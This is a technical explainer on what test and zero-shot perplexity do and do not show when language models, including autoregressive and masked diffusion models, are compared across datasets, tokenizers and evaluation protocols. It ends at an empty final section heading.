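# What test and zero-shot perplexity show, and do not show, when language models are compared across datasets

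## What does perplexity measure?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next, and perplexity is an average based on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. Lower perplexity means that those probabilities were higher on average. Speech recognition researchers introduced the measure in the 1970s, and developers still use it to rank language models. They compute test perplexity on a part of the corpus that was withheld from training, and zero-shot perplexity on other corpora.

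### From probabilities to a score

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. At each position in a text the model spreads a total probability of 1 over the whole vocabulary. To score the model, one looks up a single entry, the probability it gave to the token that really stands there. Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but the product soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so in practice everyone adds logarithms instead. The logarithm of a probability is never positive. Flipping the sign turns it into a penalty, the negative log-probability, and the sum of the penalties over a text is its negative log-likelihood. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is then

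PPL = exp(total negative log-probability / number of tokens)

Take the text "The cat sat down", with one token per word, and suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| cat | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| sat | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| down | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The penalties add up to 8.294 nats. Dividing by the four tokens gives 2.0735 nats per token, and exp(2.0735) is about 7.95. We can get the same number without logarithms by multiplying the four probabilities, which gives 0.00025, and taking the fourth root of 1/0.00025, which is also about 7.95.

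Because the penalties are logarithms, the same proportional change in any token's probability has the same effect on perplexity. Doubling the probability of "cat" from 0.02 to 0.04 would lower the perplexity to 6.69, and so would doubling the probability of "down" from 0.5 to 1. If a model gives zero probability to a token that occurs, its perplexity is infinite, so practical models give every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability.

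A perplexity of 7.95 means that, on average, the model predicted the text as well as a uniform guess among about eight tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens scores exactly V on any text, and a model that gives probability 1 to each token that actually comes next scores 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, illustrate a score between these extremes with a language of three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour probability 1/3 scores 3, while one that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each scores 1.89, although there are still three possible next words.

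This "effective number of choices" doesn't convert into a rate of correct guesses. If each token is drawn at random from two options, one of which has a 90% chance, the best achievable perplexity is 1.38, but always guessing the more common token is correct 90% of the time.

### A measure of the task, then of the model

In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled that the speech group he ran at IBM introduced perplexity to measure how hard a recognition task was. The group's recogniser looked for the word string W that maximised P(A|W) × P(W), where A is the recorded sound. The group called P(W), the probability that a speaker would say those words, the language model. Its first task used sentences from an artificial grammar, a small network that picked each next word at random from a list. Teams in a parallel project under ARPA, the US defence research agency, measured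 difficulty by a "branching factor", the arithmetic mean of the number of ways out of each state of their grammar. Jelinek thought this a false measure. His group calculated the entropy H of the sentences, the average number of bits needed to encode one under the best possible code, and reported the perplexity, 2^H.

The primary source is a 1977 conference abstract by Jelinek, Mercer and colleagues, *Perplexity: a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks*. It illustrates why the older measures, vocabulary size and branching factor, fail. A Carnegie Mellon task had a vocabulary of 1011 words and a branching factor of 35, while IBM's Raleigh task had 250 words and a branching factor of 7.32. The Carnegie Mellon task looks harder on both measures, but its perplexity per word was lower, 6.41 against 7.74.

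In this original use, perplexity described the task. The IBM group knew the true probability of every sentence because the grammar came with its probabilities. Around 1978, the group moved to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence. The true probabilities of these sentences were unknown, so the group had to estimate them from counts of three-word sequences. Perplexity then depended on both the text and the quality of the estimate.

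### Entropy plus divergence

A short derivation separates these two influences. Call the source of the text P and the model Q. Over a long text from P, the average penalty per token approaches the cross-entropy, the average of −log Q under P. Adding and subtracting the average of log P gives

log PPL = average of −log P + average of log(P/Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the per-token entropy of the source, or how unpredictable the text would be even to someone who knew P exactly. KL(P‖Q), the only one of the two terms that depends on the model, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from source to model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the source.

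Suppose a source produces the three colours red, green and blue with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.639 nats. A model with exactly those probabilities has zero divergence from the source and a long-run perplexity of exp(0.639) = 1.89, the lowest any model can achieve. The uniform model diverges from the source by 0.460 nats, so its long-run perplexity is exp(0.639 + 0.460) = 3. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) gives the general result that, for text of unlimited length, a perfect model's perplexity is the exponential of the entropy rate, and no model can have a lower one.

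For real language nobody knows where the floor is. What one can do is bound it from above, since any model's cross-entropy is at least the entropy. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, did this with a model that predicts each token from the two before it. They estimated it from 583 million tokens of text and scored it on the Brown Corpus, a million-word sample of American prose, where it reached 1.75 bits per character. They expected later models to push the bound down. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applies the same logic to a whole collection of models: the lowest average penalty any of them achieves, about 0.71 bits per byte of raw text, stands in for the entropy. This estimate is too high by whatever divergence the best model still has, and there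 is no way to see how much that is from the scores alone. (The figures from 1992 and 2025 come from different texts, so the drop between them is not purely progress in modelling.)

The decomposition is less informative when applied to one finite test file. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) gives an exact version for models that look back a fixed number of words, with the entropy computed from counts in the test text itself. That entropy is sizeable only for very short contexts. A long stretch of words rarely occurs twice in one text, so a long context usually has a single continuation. Its entropy by counting is then zero, and the divergence accounts for the entire penalty. The split between entropy and divergence therefore concerns the source behind a text, which we never observe directly.

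The order of P and Q in KL(P‖Q) matters. The average runs over text from the source, so a model is penalized heavily for giving almost no probability to things people write. Generative perplexity, a different measure, uses a second model to score a model's own output, so its average runs over that output instead. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) argues that even with an ideal scorer, and after subtracting the entropy of the output, what remains is KL(Q‖P), which does not penalize a model for leaving out whole kinds of text.

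### Held-out text

Perplexity means little if the model has already seen the test text. Brown and colleagues gave the extreme case of a model that assigns probability one to the test sample and zero to every other string of that length. Its perplexity on the sample is 1, the lowest possible, but it can predict nothing else. They also warned about subtler leaks, such as restricting their model to the characters that occur in the sample, which would have noticeably lowered the cross-entropy.

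Researchers therefore divide a corpus into three parts. They train the model on the training split, use the validation split (also called the "development set") to choose settings and compare versions, and keep the test split for the end. Jurafsky and Martin advise running on the test split once or very few times, because a researcher who keeps checking it will end up tuning to it, even without training on it. Papers on small models don't always distinguish the terms "validation" and "test", and "validation perplexity" often means test perplexity.

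Jurafsky and Martin also give a typical comparison. They trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million held-out words. Perplexity was 962 for the model that ignores context, 170 for the model that uses one previous word, and 109 for the model that uses two. Test perplexity is useful for ranking models because, when they are scored on the same text, the text's entropy cancels out. The whole drop in log perplexity from the first model to the third, 2.18 nats per word, is therefore a drop in divergence.

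Zero-shot perplexity is measured by scoring a trained model on a different corpus without further training. *Block Diffusion* (Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores for models trained on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the web corpus used to train the language model GPT-2. The test collections include Wikipedia articles, news and scientific papers. One model scored 17.54 on held-out OpenWebText, 25.32 on the Wikipedia text and 81.07 on the Penn Treebank, an older standard corpus. Because the corpora differ, the entropy of the text does not cancel when these scores are compared. Some of the rise may come from text that is harder for any model, and some from text unlike this model's training data, but the perplexities don't separate the two.

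### Two families of models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict tokens from left to right, each from the tokens before it. *Discrete Diffusion Models*, a survey by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that such a model takes L steps to generate a text of L tokens and cannot revise a token once it has produced it. The design is ideal for perplexity, which can be computed exactly because the probability of a text is the product of the next-token probabilities, as in the worked example above.

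During training, a masked diffusion model sees text in which a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, has been replaced with a mask symbol, and it learns to restore the missing tokens from those still visible on either side. To generate text, the model starts from a sequence of masks and reveals tokens over a series of steps, often several at a time. It can reveal the tokens of the same sentence in an enormous number of orders. Adding up the probabilities of all these orders is impractical, so papers report an upper bound on the perplexity and mark it with "≤".

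Arriola and colleagues also built a hybrid, block diffusion, which goes through the text from left to right in blocks and uses diffusion inside each block. Their results on OpenWebText are a fair specimen of the tables in this literature:

| Model | Test perplexity on OpenWebText |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 17.54 |
| SEDD, an earlier diffusion model | ≤ 24.10 |
| MDLM, a masked diffusion model | ≤ 22.98 |
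| Block diffusion, blocks of 4 tokens | ≤ 20.73 |

All four have about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and all trained on 524 billion tokens. At face value the autoregressive model wins, ahead of masked diffusion by 0.27 nats per token. Before believing that, or drawing anything further from it, a reader would want to know several things:

- Which text did the researchers hold out, and how did they cut it into pieces short enough for the model? Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that the usual method of cutting long texts into non-overlapping windows favours models with a longer context window.
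- Did every model use the same tokenizer? Perplexity is an average per token, and Jurafsky and Martin accept comparisons only between models with identical vocabularies. Bits per byte, which divides by the length of the raw text instead, is one way around this.
- Did the researchers join short texts end to end or pad them out, and can something as mundane as the batch size shift the result?
- How far below 22.98 is the masked diffusion model's exact perplexity? Some of the 0.27 nats could be slack in the bound.
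- Why does the ranking flip on other corpora? On biomedical papers from PubMed the autoregressive model scored 48.59 and MDLM at most 43.13.
- Does the model with the lower perplexity write better text, or do better at anything a user would ask of it? Jurafsky and Martin say that the two usually go together, and still recommend checking on a real task.

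## How is perplexity measured on a held-out split?

To score an autoregressive model on held-out text, an evaluator chooses the text, settles its formatting, tokenizes it, splits it into windows, decides what to put before the first token, scores each token once, and exponentiates the average negative log-probability. Every step involves a choice that papers often don't mention. Together, these choices can change a score by several percent, which is as much as many of the improvements that papers report.

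### Choosing the text

One Billion Word has an official test split, and Arriola and colleagues report their scores on it. OpenWebText doesn't, so they hold out the last 100,000 documents. *BlockGen* (Deschenaux and Gulcehre, 2026), a later paper on block diffusion, does the same. The main advantage of this rule is that anyone who applies it to the same copy of the corpus gets the same held-out text.

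If a held-out split comes from the end of a file whose documents are ordered by date or source, it may be easier or harder to predict than the rest, and you can't tell this from the score. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem in its 825 GiB collection of 22 text datasets by drawing the validation and test documents uniformly at random. Each split contained 0.1% of the data, which was still more than 1 GiB.

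Neither method keeps out duplicates. Gao and colleagues removed repeated documents and still warn that some may occur in more than one split. Duplicates lower perplexity because the model can partly recite them from training. Suppose that 1% of the held-out tokens also occur in the training data, and that the model's loss on them averages 0.5 nats per token instead of the usual 2.86 because it has memorised them. A perplexity that should be 17.54 would come out as 17.13. Arriola and colleagues' training run of 524 billion tokens amounts to 60 passes through OpenWebText, which gives the model many chances to memorise. Scoring two models on the same contaminated text doesn't cancel the error, because the model that memorised more gets a larger reduction.

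Developers also use OpenWebText's single held-out part to choose settings during training, and then report their results on it. Arriola and colleagues searched for the best range of masking rates (the share of tokens hidden during training) roughly every 5,000 updates, or about thirty times during the 150,000 updates of their final training phase. Deschenaux and Gulcehre note that these searches ran on the validation set. The effect on the reported perplexity is probably tiny, because each search tuned only two numbers and minimised the variance of the training loss, not the perplexity. Deschenaux and Gulcehre also trained models with a simpler loss and no search. After 250,000 updates, these matched Arriola and colleagues' method, with perplexities of 20.9 for blocks of 4 tokens and 22.8 for blocks of 16.

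Picking a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) by its score on the reporting split is riskier. If four checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the lowest score will on average be about one standard deviation of that noise below the true value. With thirty checkpoints, it will be about two standard deviations below.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Dimensions Are Equal*, use separate data to choose a checkpoint and to test it. They replace some attention layers of pretrained models with approximations that need less computation, then train the result for 512 updates. Every 128 updates they score it on the same 32 blocks of validation text, and they keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss. They evaluate only that checkpoint on the test split of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

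### Cutting it into windows

WikiText-103 is stored as separate entries, which Sun and colleagues join with two newlines. The model then has to predict the line breaks too, and these lower the average penalty because a break after a finished paragraph is usually easy to guess. Formatting causes more trouble with corpora from outside the training data, as the discussion of zero-shot scores will show. Both OpenWebText papers use the same tokenizer, GPT-2's.

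A model with a context window of 1,024 tokens can't process a 5,000-token article at once, so the evaluator has to split it. Evaluators usually use non-overlapping windows (tokens 1 to 1,024, then 1,025 to 2,048, and so on) and treat each window as if nothing came before it. This takes little compute because the model runs only once per window, but the early tokens of every window get almost no context, which makes them harder to predict.

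With a sliding window, the evaluator moves forward by a step smaller than the window, called the stride, and scores only the tokens that no earlier window has covered. The other tokens in the window provide context. With a 1,024-token window, a stride of 512 gives every token after the first window at least 512 tokens of context, but takes about twice as much computation as non-overlapping windows. A stride of 1 gives each of those tokens the full context, but takes about a thousand times as much computation.

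An invented example gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that a token with k tokens before it costs 2.5 + 2/√k nats, and that this holds for two models, one with a window of 1,024 tokens and one with 4,096. Leaving aside the very first window, their perplexities are:

| Method | Window of 1,024 | Window of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping windows | 13.77 | 12.96 |
| Stride of half a window | 13.11 | 12.64 |
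| Stride of one token | 12.97 | 12.57 |

The model with the longer window should score better because it can use more context. Its loss is 0.03 nats per token lower when every token has full context. Scoring in non-overlapping windows doubles the gap to 0.06, because the model with the shorter window starts without context four times as often.

Real models will have different curves, but the bias has the same direction whenever extra context helps. Biderman and colleagues credit Press and colleagues with demonstrating the bias in 2020, and think researchers still discuss it too little given its importance. It doesn't affect the OpenWebText comparisons, because those models all have 1,024-token windows, but it does affect comparisons between a WikiText score from 1,024-token windows and one from Sun and colleagues' 4,096-token blocks.

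Most evaluators join all the documents into one long string before cutting it into windows, but Gao and colleagues scored each document separately. They counted each token once, although some tokens had more context than others. How much this matters depends on the length of the documents. The average PubMed abstract in The Pile has about 390 tokens (at the collection's average of 0.293 GPT-2 tokens per byte), so a model that scores abstracts one at a time starts without context about every 390 tokens. Joining the abstracts and cutting at 1,024 tokens gives fewer such starts, but the subject changes abruptly in the middle of a window, and the earlier abstract helps little in predicting the next. The average book in The Pile's largest book collection has roughly 160,000 tokens, so there the choice of window matters far more than whether the documents are joined.

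The EleutherAI harness, lm-eval, which Biderman and colleagues maintain, has a default configuration for each task but lets users change any part of it. A paper that names only the harness therefore does not fully specify these choices.

### Start and end tokens

The first token of a window has no context. Sun and colleagues add no special tokens and leave the first token unscored, so each block of 4,096 tokens produces 4,095 penalties. Other evaluators put a special start token before the text and score the first real token after it, which gets a high penalty. Suppose that penalty is 8 nats when the average is 2.86. It raises the perplexity of a 1,024-token window only from 17.54 to 17.63, but it raises the perplexity of a 25-token sentence scored by itself by about 23%.

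Papers also differ in where they put end tokens, which normally mark where a document stops. Deschenaux and Gulcehre put one between consecutive documents in OpenWebText. The developers of MDLM, whose set-up Arriola and colleagues took over, instead put a start token at the beginning of every training window and an end token at the end, regardless of where documents began and ended. A model trained this way produces texts of exactly one window. Arriola and colleagues wanted to generate longer texts, so they retrained their autoregressive, SEDD and MDLM baselines without the two tokens, and left them out of their own block diffusion models too. But they did this retraining for the text-generation experiments, and in their table of perplexities they still credit the autoregressive score of 17.54 to MDLM's developers.

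The table therefore compares an autoregressive model trained with the inserted tokens to block diffusion models trained without them. An end token that always comes last adds almost no loss once the model has learned the pattern. If the evaluator counts it as one of 1,023 scored tokens, it can lower the perplexity by at most 0.05, from 17.59 on the real text to 17.54. The best block diffusion model in the table scored 20.73, so correcting for the end token wouldn't change the ranking.

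An end token between documents slightly lowers perplexity by adding to the token count. Without one, the model has to predict the first word of an unrelated article straight after the last word of the previous one. With one, it predicts the end token and then the first word. By the chain rule of probability, the losses on these two predictions add up to roughly the loss on the single prediction they replace. The total loss barely changes, but it is averaged over one more token per document. The median OpenWebText document has 717 tokens, and one extra token per 717 lowers a perplexity of about 17 by about 0.07.

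### Adding up

In the last step, Deschenaux and Gulcehre apply the perplexity formula once to all non-padding tokens in the validation set. Every token has equal weight, so a long document counts for more than a short one. Averaging over batches first can give a different result, a problem related to packing and padding.

Here are the four protocols next to each other:

| Source | Held-out text | How the text is cut | Special tokens |
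|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Random 0.1% of The Pile | Each document separately | Not compared here |
| Sun and colleagues | Official WikiText-103 test split | Entries joined by two newlines, then independent blocks of 4,096 tokens; incomplete last block dropped | None |
| Arriola and colleagues, own models | Last 100,000 documents of OpenWebText | Documents joined, then windows of 1,024 tokens | None |
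| Deschenaux and Gulcehre | Last 100,000 documents of OpenWebText | Documents joined, then windows of 1,024 tokens | End token between documents |

Dropping the incomplete last block loses at most 4,095 tokens, which matters only if the test set is small.

### How certain is the score?

A perplexity reported to two decimal places, such as 17.54, would still change if the developers used different held-out documents or trained the model again.

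The uncertainty from the choice of documents depends more on the number of documents than on the number of tokens, because tokens in the same document tend to be similarly hard to predict. Suppose the average penalty per document has a standard deviation of 0.4 nats. With 100,000 documents of similar length, the standard error is 0.4/√100,000, or 0.0013 nats. At 95% confidence, that is about ±0.04 on a perplexity of 17.54. With the same spread, Sun and colleagues' 32 validation blocks would give a standard error of 0.07 nats, and the perplexity could be off by about 14% either way. Gao and colleagues scored GPT-3 on only a tenth of the test documents for most of The Pile's datasets, because OpenAI charged for access to the model. By the same formula, using a tenth of the documents makes the standard error about three times as large.

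Comparing two models on the same text is much more precise, since a hard document is usually hard for both. The evaluator takes the difference between the two models' penalties on each document and computes the standard error of those differences. If they have a standard deviation of only 0.05 nats, 32 blocks give a standard error of 0.009 instead of 0.07. A small, fixed set of validation blocks can therefore be good enough for choosing between checkpoints, even though it gives a poor estimate of the perplexity itself. The evaluator can also estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap, by repeatedly drawing documents at random with replacement, recomputing the difference each time, and looking at the spread.

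None of this accounts for the randomness of training. Training again with a different random seed gives a slightly different score. If the claim is that one architecture predicts better than another, training one model of each gives a sample size of one per architecture, however long the test text is.

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, treat the training seed as the unit of replication. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and they added a small memory to the component that chooses them. To check whether the memory harmed perplexity, they trained each design with three seeds in each of two model families. They calculated the change in perplexity relative to the unmodified design for each seed, then computed a 95% confidence interval from the three changes. They also used a bootstrap over text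 sequences to study individual checkpoints, but did not count those samples as additional training runs.

In the family based on the small model SmolLM2, the memory raised perplexity by 0.19%, with an interval from 0.12% to 0.25%. In the family based on Gemma, the change was −0.06%, with an interval from −0.45% to +0.32%. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread between seeds, so each interval has to extend 4.30 standard errors on each side, where a large sample would need 1.96. The intervals imply that the change in perplexity varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only about 0.03% for SmolLM2 and 0.16% for Gemma. But these models started from pretrained weights, and models trained from scratch may well vary more. Javat and Kazakov had decided beforehand to tolerate an increase of up to 1%, so the SmolLM2 result passed even though the increase was probably real.

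Sun and colleagues trained with a single seed. On the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, their method reached a perplexity of 27.50, against 31.71 for the best alternative, and a different seed is unlikely to eliminate a difference that large. The order of the weaker methods is less certain. DiJiang scored 36.05 and Performer 37.03, and both use random numbers to approximate attention, so a new seed would change the approximation itself.

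Scores for masked diffusion models have another source of noise, because the evaluator hides a random selection of tokens before scoring. The score therefore varies slightly between runs on the same text, whereas an autoregressive model's score stays the same apart from rounding. Arriola and colleagues use one random masking rate for each block of tokens, and spread the rates evenly to reduce the noise. For their main models, Deschenaux and Gulcehre average eight random draws and found the result stable across seeds.

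### Why do two autoregressive baselines differ?

The autoregressive model in Arriola and colleagues' table has a perplexity of 17.54 on OpenWebText, while the one in Deschenaux and Gulcehre's table has 16.7. Both evaluations use the same tokenizer, the same context length and the last 100,000 documents, but the perplexities differ by 5%, or 0.05 nats per token.

Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Deschenaux and Gulcehre's model had already reached a perplexity of 17.0 after 250,000 updates, a quarter of its full run. With 512 windows per batch, that is about 131 billion tokens, while Arriola and colleagues report 524 billion for the models in their table.

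Special tokens don't explain much of the gap either. Deschenaux and Gulcehre's end tokens between documents change perplexity by perhaps 0.07. The other set-up has an end token in every window, which makes its 17.54 slightly too low, so correcting for it would widen the gap. The seed is also an unlikely cause if Javat and Kazakov's results are any guide, since a 5% difference is about thirty times the larger of their two standard deviations.

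The size of the network is a better candidate. Both papers describe 12 layers, a hidden size of 768 and 12 attention heads, but Arriola and colleagues report 110 million parameters and Deschenaux and Gulcehre report 170 million. Part of the difference may come from how the papers count the tables that hold 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so each table has about 38 million parameters. A model needs one table for reading tokens and another for predicting them, though some designs share one for both. Or perhaps Deschenaux and Gulcehre's model really is larger. The training code may also differ. For instance, Arriola and colleagues use the optimiser AdamW, while Deschenaux and Gulcehre use Adam without weight decay. The published descriptions don't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

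Differences like this are not unusual. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison in which three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, produced widely different scores and ranked the models differently. They warn against copying numbers from one technical report to another.

The choice of baseline can change a paper's conclusion. Deschenaux and Gulcehre's best model, trained on a mixture of block sizes from 1 to 16 tokens, has a perplexity of at most 17.5. It appears to match autoregressive models when compared with a baseline of 17.54, but it is still 0.05 nats per token behind their own baseline of 16.7. Their own baseline is the fairer one, because the same team trained both models with the same data preparation.

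The gap between autoregressive models and MDLM shifts in the same way. In Arriola and colleagues' table it is 0.27 nats per token. In Deschenaux and Gulcehre's main table it is 0.33, based on their own autoregressive perplexity of 16.7 and an MDLM perplexity of 23.2 that they took from an earlier paper. When they trained both models themselves for 250,000 updates, the perplexities were 17.0 and 24.9, a gap of 0.38. The 0.33 is the least reliable of the three because it compares training runs from two different teams.

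## Can models with different tokenizers be compared by perplexity?

Models with different tokenizers can't be compared directly by perplexity, because perplexity is computed from the average loss per token and so depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes out of the text. Suppose two models give the same probability to a text of 1,000 bytes, for a total loss of 300 nats each. If one tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first model's perplexity is about 3.3 and the second's is about 4.5.

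| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Nats per token | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Perplexity | 3.32 | 4.48 |
| Bits per byte | 0.433 | 0.433 |

Model A looks much better by per-token perplexity, although it predicts the text no better than model B. Model B's tokens are longer, so the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens.

Small differences in token count also affect perplexity. Arriola and colleagues' autoregressive model has a perplexity of 17.54 on OpenWebText. A tokenizer that produced 3% fewer tokens would raise this to 19.16, even if the probability of the text stayed the same.

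*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that scores language models on text from many sources, notes that models with larger vocabularies tend to have higher perplexities. The main reason is that a larger vocabulary contains longer tokens. The usual explanation is that the model has more tokens to choose from, but I think that is half right at best for sub-word tokenizers, because a trained model gives almost no probability to most of its vocabulary.

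### Per-word perplexity and bits per byte

The remedy is to divide the total penalty by something that belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer:

per-word perplexity = exp(total nats / number of words)

bits per byte = total nats / (number of bytes × ln 2)

To convert a published perplexity PPL, one needs the number of tokens T, and either the number of words W or the number of bytes B:

per-word perplexity = PPL^(T/W)

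bits per byte = (T/B) × log₂(PPL)

If the text in the example has 170 words, both models have a per-word perplexity of 5.84. (Anyone copying the formulas from Biderman and colleagues should use the shorter of their two for bits per byte. The longer one has a surplus minus sign and would give negative scores.)

Converting perplexity to bits per byte is easy, but papers often leave out the number of tokens per byte (T/B). GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.293 tokens per byte on average across The Pile, and at that rate a perplexity of 17.54 is 1.21 bits per byte. Ordinary English prose needs fewer tokens per byte. At 0.22 tokens per byte, the same perplexity is 0.91 bits per byte.

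Perplexity per word also depends on how the words are counted. Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing*, scored language models on newspaper editorials from the Dundee Corpus, a collection of eye-tracking data. Counting punctuation marks as separate words, they had 60,916 words and got a perplexity of 87.6 for GPT-2. The corpus itself attaches punctuation to the neighbouring word and has 56,212 words. With that count, GPT-2's perplexity would be about 127. There is less room for disagreement about how to count bytes.

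A third option is to divide by the token count of one reference tokenizer. *ChocoLlama* (2024), which adapted Meta's Llama models to Dutch, did this to compare training perplexities. After normalisation, a version of Llama 2 with its original tokenizer and another with a Dutch tokenizer ended training with similar perplexities. Llama 3 had a lower perplexity than both, even without Dutch adaptation.

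For a fixed text, all these measures rank models in the same order, because each divides a model's total penalty by a number that is the same for every model. Ordinary perplexity also gives that order if the models share a tokenizer, so switching to bits per byte can change a ranking only when the tokenizers differ.

### What a common unit does not repair

Bits per byte can be compared across models only if they predicted the same bytes, and preprocessing can change those bytes. If a tokenizer lower-cases the text, the model never has to predict a capital letter. The probability it gives to "may" also covers "May" and "MAY", so its loss is lower than it would be on the original text. Dividing by the original number of bytes doesn't correct for this.

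Cleaning a text doesn't always make it easier to predict, though. In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested a 24-layer model on two versions of 100 million characters of Wikipedia. It scored 0.99 bits per character on the raw version and 1.08 on a version with only lower-case letters and spaces. The raw version was probably easier because it contains a lot of repetitive markup. Both scores are in bits per character, but they are for different texts.

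Unknown-word symbols cause a similar problem. A model with a fixed list of words replaces any word not on the list with a single symbol, and is scored on predicting that symbol. A model whose vocabulary contained only this symbol would have a perplexity of 1 on any text. Tokenizers such as GPT-2's avoid this by falling back on single bytes.

Hao and colleagues trained 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it, on several corpora. On the Dundee editorials, the model trained on the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 205.7, and the one trained on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, had 358.6. Both scores use the same word count. Hao and colleagues suggest that the Penn Treebank's small vocabulary lowered that model's score, though it also helps that the Penn Treebank is newspaper text, like the editorials.

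Hao and colleagues then correlated the models' penalties with penalties computed from the next-word guesses of 272 volunteers on 16 sentences. This reversed the order of the two models, with correlations of 0.331 for the Penn Treebank model and 0.455 for the WikiText-2 model. I doubt vocabulary explains the whole reversal, because agreement with human guesses is partly a different quality from low perplexity. Among neural models trained on the same corpus, and so with the same vocabulary, LSTMs (an older type of network) had lower perplexity, but Transformers agreed better with the human guesses.

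Another problem is that one string can be tokenized in several ways. Suppose a vocabulary contains "un", "happy" and "unhappy", and the model gives probability 0.0100 to the single token and 0.0005 to the two-token sequence. The string "unhappy" then has a probability of 0.0105, but the score counts only the 0.0100 for the sequence the tokenizer produces. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) describes the rest as probability lost to token sequences that never occur, and notes that summing over all of them is infeasible.

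An autoregressive model's "exact" perplexity is exact for the token sequence but only an upper bound for the string. The bound is tight, and *Paloma* cites measurements that typically put the gap below 0.5%. If that means 0.5% of the total negative log-likelihood, correcting for the gap would typically lower a perplexity of 17.54 to no less than 17.29.

To close the gap, an evaluator can convert the token-level model into a byte-level one. The evaluator goes through the text one byte at a time and keeps track of the tokenizations that fit the bytes so far. The probability of the next byte is the total probability of all the continuations that start with it. The number of possible tokenizations grows too fast to keep them all, so in practice the evaluator keeps only the most probable ones and runs the model on each. The extra computation is rarely worth it for ranking models unless their scores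 are within half a percent of each other.

Context windows are also measured in tokens, so windows of the same length can cover different amounts of text. A window of 1,024 tokens covers 4,096 bytes at four bytes per token and 4,608 bytes at four and a half. The model with longer tokens has more text as context, which lowers its bits per byte. That is an advantage for the model as a whole, but it isn't evidence of a better architecture.

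In their evaluation software, Biderman and colleagues treat a model and its tokenizer as a single system, and bits per byte can compare two such systems. To test which of two network designs predicts better, it is safer to train both designs with the same tokenizer. *Paloma* provides a standard vocabulary for such experiments and recommends bits per byte when the vocabularies have to differ.

### The Transformer-XL score on LM1B

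Arriola and colleagues' table of results on One Billion Word (LM1B) mixes two units:

| Model | Test perplexity on LM1B | Average taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL Base | 23.5 | Words |
| Autoregressive Transformer | 22.83 | BERT tokens |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 4 tokens | ≤ 28.23 | BERT tokens |
| MDLM | ≤ 31.78 | BERT tokens |

The lower three rows use the uncased tokenizer of BERT, an older Google model. This tokenizer has about 30,000 entries, splits rarer words into pieces and lower-cases all text. The perplexity of 23.5 comes from Dai and colleagues' paper and is for a model with 0.46 billion parameters.

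Dai and colleagues don't give the size of their LM1B vocabulary, but it almost certainly consists of whole words. The tokenizer in their code is word-level, and they compare their perplexity of 23.5 with earlier word-level results on the benchmark. One of these is the 51.3 reported in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the corpus. The corpus's standard vocabulary has 793,471 entries, and an unknown-word symbol replaces the 0.28% of test words outside it. Dai and colleagues' table also lists a perplexity of 24.1 for a model of the same size as theirs from *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018), which describes a vocabulary of about 800,000 word types.

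The 23.5 and the 22.83 therefore can't be ranked as they stand. Converting the 22.83 to a per-word perplexity requires the number of BERT tokens per word, which the table doesn't give. At 1.009 tokens per word, it would equal 23.5, so the order would reverse if the tokenizer split more than about one word in a hundred into two pieces. In news text full of names, it must split many more than that. The Transformer's per-word perplexity would be 26.7 at 1.05 tokens per word and 31.2 at 1.10.

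Correcting for lower-casing would widen the gap. Chelba and colleagues don't list lower-casing among their preparation steps, so Transformer-XL had to predict capitals and the BERT-tokenized model didn't.

The unknown-word symbol lowers Transformer-XL's perplexity. If spelling out an unknown word took 15 nats more than predicting the symbol, the 0.28% of words that are unknown would add 0.042 nats per word and raise the perplexity from 23.5 to 24.5. The break-even point would then be 1.023 tokens per word, which BERT's tokenizer very probably still exceeds.

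So the printed order is most likely wrong, and Transformer-XL was the better predictor. I wouldn't put a number on the difference, because the two set-ups also prepare the sentences differently. This doesn't affect the table's comparison between autoregressive and diffusion models, which can be made using the 22.83 alone.

### How often would the ranking change?

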